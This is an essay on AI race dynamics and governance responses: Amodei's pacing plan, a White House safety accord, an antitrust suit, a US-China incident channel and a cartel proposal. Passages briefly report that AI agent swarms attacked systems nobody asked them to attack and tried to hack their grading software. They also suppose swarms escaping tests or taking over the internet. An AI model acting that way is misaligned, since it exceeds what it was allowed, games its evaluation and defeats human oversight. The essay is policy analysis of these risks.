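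In Armstrong and colleagues' model, bitter rivals took greater risks when they learned they were closely matched. The model's teams have no way to agree to slow down, so this result may not count against evaluators and inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that could see each other stop could stop together, provided they trusted each other to be rational.

The incentives to hide and to strike also depend on what outsiders learn. An inspector could tell a rival whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing how good its models were. Competitors would then know that nobody was cheating, but they wouldn't learn that they were, say, only a month behind. The inspector could give detailed results to a regulator in confidence.

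The two kinds of information are harder to separate when a rival fears a breakthrough, because telling the rival that there hasn't been one reveals something about the leader's position. Openness would also make matters worse if the leader really was about to pull away. But secrecy doesn't reliably slow a race either. In September 2026, a false rumour about Anthropic set 10,000 of OpenAI's agents to work. Sharing information is most likely to help if it comes with a limit that both sides want to keep, and if it happens before one side is far ahead.

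### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei gave two reasons for proposing such limits in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

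He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He argued that now even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it was.

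His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and would pace progress at the frontier. The speed limits would most directly slow the growth of a lead, but they would need a reliable way to measure speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 2 times as fast, but would not have been surprised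 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If the legal limit were 2, a company and a regulator could use the same evidence to reach opposite conclusions about whether the company had complied. A limit on the compute used for research would be easier to check, though better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

President Trump resisted calls to slow down AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up, according to Sedensky's Associated Press story *Bessent* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for a change in competition law, according to another Associated Press report that month. He also said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Elon Musk had also spoken in favour of slowing down, according to a lawsuit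 against his company and three others. These statements do not amount to an agreement on how fast anyone may develop AI.

### Does the plan suit the leader?

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect its own position. His essays give the accusation some support. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he wrote that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example works better if the company is in the lead. He also wants to keep American export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

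A common speed limit would tend to preserve the order of the race, but it could also help those who were behind. In the example of a six-month lead at ten times the old speed, a follower with half the leader's compute was behind by 90 months of old-pace progress at the end of the first year. If a limit had kept both to the old pace, the gap would have stayed at six months. A follower that expected to copy or steal the leader's work would see less benefit in a limit, because it might close the gap without one.

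China would be in a less comfortable position, because it would have to accept second place while the United States continued to restrict the chips it needed to catch up. Beijing could accept a limit more easily if it got something in return, such as a share of the benefits, access to some chips or a right to inspect American sites. Amodei argues for keeping the chip controls on the grounds that authoritarian governments might abuse powerful AI and that compliance is hard to verify. Chinese leaders could raise the same objections about the United States.

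Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader has more reason than a laggard to prefer a pause, so one would expect a company near the front to call for a slowdown. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it accepted limits that reduced its lead.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems far beyond human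 ability.

It calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any unintended hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again.
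- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

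An outside auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord also doesn't limit speed or include any Chinese company. It could still make the race safer if the companies kept to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two bitter rivals have known capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If neither could go below 0.5, the stronger team could choose 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall to 30 per cent.

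That improvement depends on each company believing that its rivals can't secretly go below the minimum. Moral pressure might be enough for six companies that expect to keep dealing with the same president and the same customers, but it is a weak protection when one of them thinks it could win the race by rushing for a few months.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety.

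American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. It doesn't forbid executives from expressing the same opinion in public, so the plaintiffs would have to show an agreement. An explicit deal to limit the speed of research, such as Amodei's second step, would be much easier to challenge in court than speeches or shared safety tests.

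Even an unsuccessful antitrust lawsuit could discourage companies from talking to each other. A law that limited the pace of AI development equally for everyone would avoid much of the difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government and not a private agreement. An antitrust waiver would be quicker but would need narrow terms and outside supervision, or companies could use safety meetings to protect their profits.

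### What the US-China hotline covers

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" with China for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky reports. The proposal concerned accidents, not the speed of development. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

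The two governments announced an agreement at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House and the Chinese State Council both said the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

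On 3 October, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) described the notification system as one the United States had yet to propose. Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. By 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

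Such a channel could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If a swarm of American agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. If the US quickly warned them and gave technical details that helped them stop the agents, they would find it easier to believe that the attack was an accident. A government could also send the same message to disguise a deliberate attack, so the technical details would be better evidence of an accident than an apology.

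A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular tests of the line and agreed examples of what counts as an incident would help build that habit.

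Neither commitment requires a country to reveal a breakthrough or to let others verify that it has not made one. The hotline could so reduce the danger from accidents without weakening the main reason for a preventive attack. It might still let a frightened government ask about a rumour before acting on it.

### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that rivals would accept the intrusive inspections that AI arms control needs. In the RAND collection, they suggest that the leading states and companies could instead form a cartel to control who else gets the most advanced AI. Its members would cooperate because each would gain from keeping the technology scarce.

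The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. From the mid-1970s they also cooperated with other suppliers to restrict exports of nuclear equipment. They could do this without inspecting each other's weapons. An AI cartel could likewise concentrate on the supply of chips, chipmaking machines and model files.

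Companies would have to belong to the cartel because they own most of the technology. Their profits would give them a reason to join, but also a reason to cheat by selling to customers outside it. Chinese developers would have to stop releasing their best models for anyone to download, which has been one of their main ways of competing with American companies. The competition laws that make a joint slowdown difficult could also apply to a cartel, unless governments authorised it.

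Countries outside the cartel would have good reason to object, since its members could charge them high prices or refuse to supply them. A cartel would also do little to reduce its members' fear of each other. The United States and China might agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else and still suspect each other of hiding the next breakthrough.
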